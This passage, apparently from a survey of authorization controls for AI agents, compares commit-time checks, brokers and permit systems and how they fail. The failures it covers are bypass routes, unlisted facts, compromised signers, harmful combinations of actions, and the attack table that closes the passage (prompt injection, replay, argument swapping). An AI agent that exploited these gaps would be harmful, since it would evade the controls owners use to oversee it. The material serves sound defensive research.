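Commit-time authorization has a similar delay when separate services hold the approval and the item, because withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a time-limited grant that the approval service has already issued. Keeping both records in one service avoids this delay.

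An owner who runs her own deployment service should therefore build the check into it. For cloud services she can't change, a broker is more practical, and a delay of a few seconds in revocation is acceptable for most changes she can undo.

### Effects that bypass the check

Both designs protect only the effects that pass through them. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proof assumes that no change bypasses the protected service, and He and Yu's assumes that the cloud platform rejects every agent that tries to bypass the broker. A forgotten administrator password on the release agent's server would defeat either design.

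Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a paper from the company that develops the system of that name, tries to measure this risk. Faramesh runs an action only if the request carries a signed permit for it. Fatmi defines coverage as

coverage = 1 − (actions run without a valid permit ÷ all attempts to run an action).

Coverage was 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 when the test included attempts to bypass the system. By this definition, any value below 1 means that some actions ran without a permit. In normal operation, that was about seven in 10,000 attempted actions. Yet the paper reports that none of its listed bypass attempts succeeded. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but this explanation doesn't fully reconcile the two results.

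Even perfect coverage in such a test would apply only to the routes that the test included.

### Facts that the policy omits

A policy can protect only against changes in the facts it lists. Santos-Grueiro examined the repairs for the 17 flaws in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. For 14 of the flaws, the repair checks something that commit-time authorization always requires, such as whether the arguments match the approval. For the other three, the policy would also have had to list a particular outside fact: the contents of a script, the program that a short name refers to, or the target of a folder link.

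These facts are easy to miss before an attack, though they look obvious afterwards. Listing everything doesn't solve the problem, because irrelevant changes then block legitimate work. When He and Yu set the broker to reject any request whose target had changed, it rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload where the changes included edits to descriptions and tags.

### Issuers that sign false evidence

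A signature proves which service made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If an attacker takes over the approval service, it can sign approvals that no person gave, and CommitGate will accept them. A mistake can have the same result. In the ticket example, if the approval service attached version 8 to approval 3, the justification would look complete.

The broker's admission system has this problem with its evidence about the state of the infrastructure. It can detect unsigned or malformed evidence, but He and Yu acknowledge that a compromised monitoring system with a valid key could still supply false readings. Keeping approvals and evidence in separate services helps only if an attacker who controls one service can't supply everything the justification needs.

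### Harm within valid authority

Neither design checks whether an authorized action is wise, so both would issue a refund that the owner approved because of a false record.

Actions that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. In an example from He and Yu, an agent opens a firewall, expands a role's permissions, rolls back a service and exports its logs. Each step might pass review as part of repairing a fault, but together the steps could expose private data.

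Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and identify limiting such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems. A running total works for payments because amounts can be added, but there is no equally simple way to add up a firewall change and an exported log.

### When the defence and the judge share a rule

Several of the perfect scores above are less informative than they look. In Santos-Grueiro's study of service tasks, the protected service and the program that judged the results applied the same authorization rule, so, as the paper states, the protected runs have no unauthorized effects by construction. If the rule omits an important fact, the service allows the harmful change and the judging program counts it as authorized.

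FIDES had similar help when it was tested on AgentDojo. The benchmark doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. These labels covered every place where an attack would appear, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

In He and Yu's tests, the broker correctly handled all 1,000 cases of each of nine faults. The faults, such as an expired policy version or a reused certificate, correspond closely to the broker's own checks. The tests confirm that those checks work, but they don't cover attacks that the designers hadn't considered.

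A defence's score can depend heavily on who writes the rule used to judge it. For example, Santos-Grueiro mentions a competing paper in which a reimplementation of commit-time authorization made invalid changes 44.5% of the time. The reimplementation used a different policy and service, so the figure isn't a fair measure of the original.

A test that uses the same rule as the defence can still reveal software errors, gaps between checking an action and carrying it out, unnecessary refusals and delay. To find facts the rule leaves out, someone other than the designer has to decide what counts as harm and then inspect what actually changed.

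### Attacks and defences compared

The table compares the four groups of defences. Each entry holds only under the condition beside it. The entries are inferred from how the defences work, because no study has tested all these combinations. Commit-time authorization protects against replay only if the policy limits each approval to one use.

| Attack | Training and detectors | Data labels | Task-scoped, expiring permissions | Check at the commit point |
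|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to take an unapproved action | Reduced, if the model or detector recognizes the attack | Prevented, if the source is labelled untrusted and the policy covers the action | Reduced, if the task doesn't need the action | Prevented, if no valid grant covers the action |
| False information without instructions | Reduced, if the model sees contradicting evidence | Reduced, if the task can proceed without the source | Untouched, if the task permits the action | Untouched, if the policy doesn't verify the claim |
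| Malicious code in a plugin | Untouched, if the call looks ordinary | Untouched, if the code has its own access to data and networks | Reduced, if the limits also apply to the plugin's code | Reduced, if protected services accept only checked requests |
| Arguments replaced after approval | Untouched, if the change comes after the model's call | Untouched, if the change comes after the label check | Reduced, if the policy restricts the new values | Prevented, if the approval covers every relevant argument |
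| Replay of a used approval | Untouched, if the attacker resends the request directly | Untouched, if the original request was trusted | Reduced, if the permission expires before the second use | Prevented, if the approval is single-use and the service records its use with the effect |
| Reuse after the facts have changed | Reduced, if the model checks the current facts | Untouched, if the old request was trusted | Reduced, if the permission ends with the task | Prevented, if the policy lists the fact that changed |
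| Blocked or delayed revocation | Reduced, if a notice reaches the model in time | Untouched, if the old request was trusted | Reduced, if the permission expires soon and clocks are accurate | Reduced, if the service refuses when it lacks recent confirmation |
| Harm from a series of permitted actions | Reduced, if the model recognizes the pattern | Reduced, if the harm is a leak of labelled data | Reduced, if the policy limits the total | Untouched, if every action has its own valid grant |
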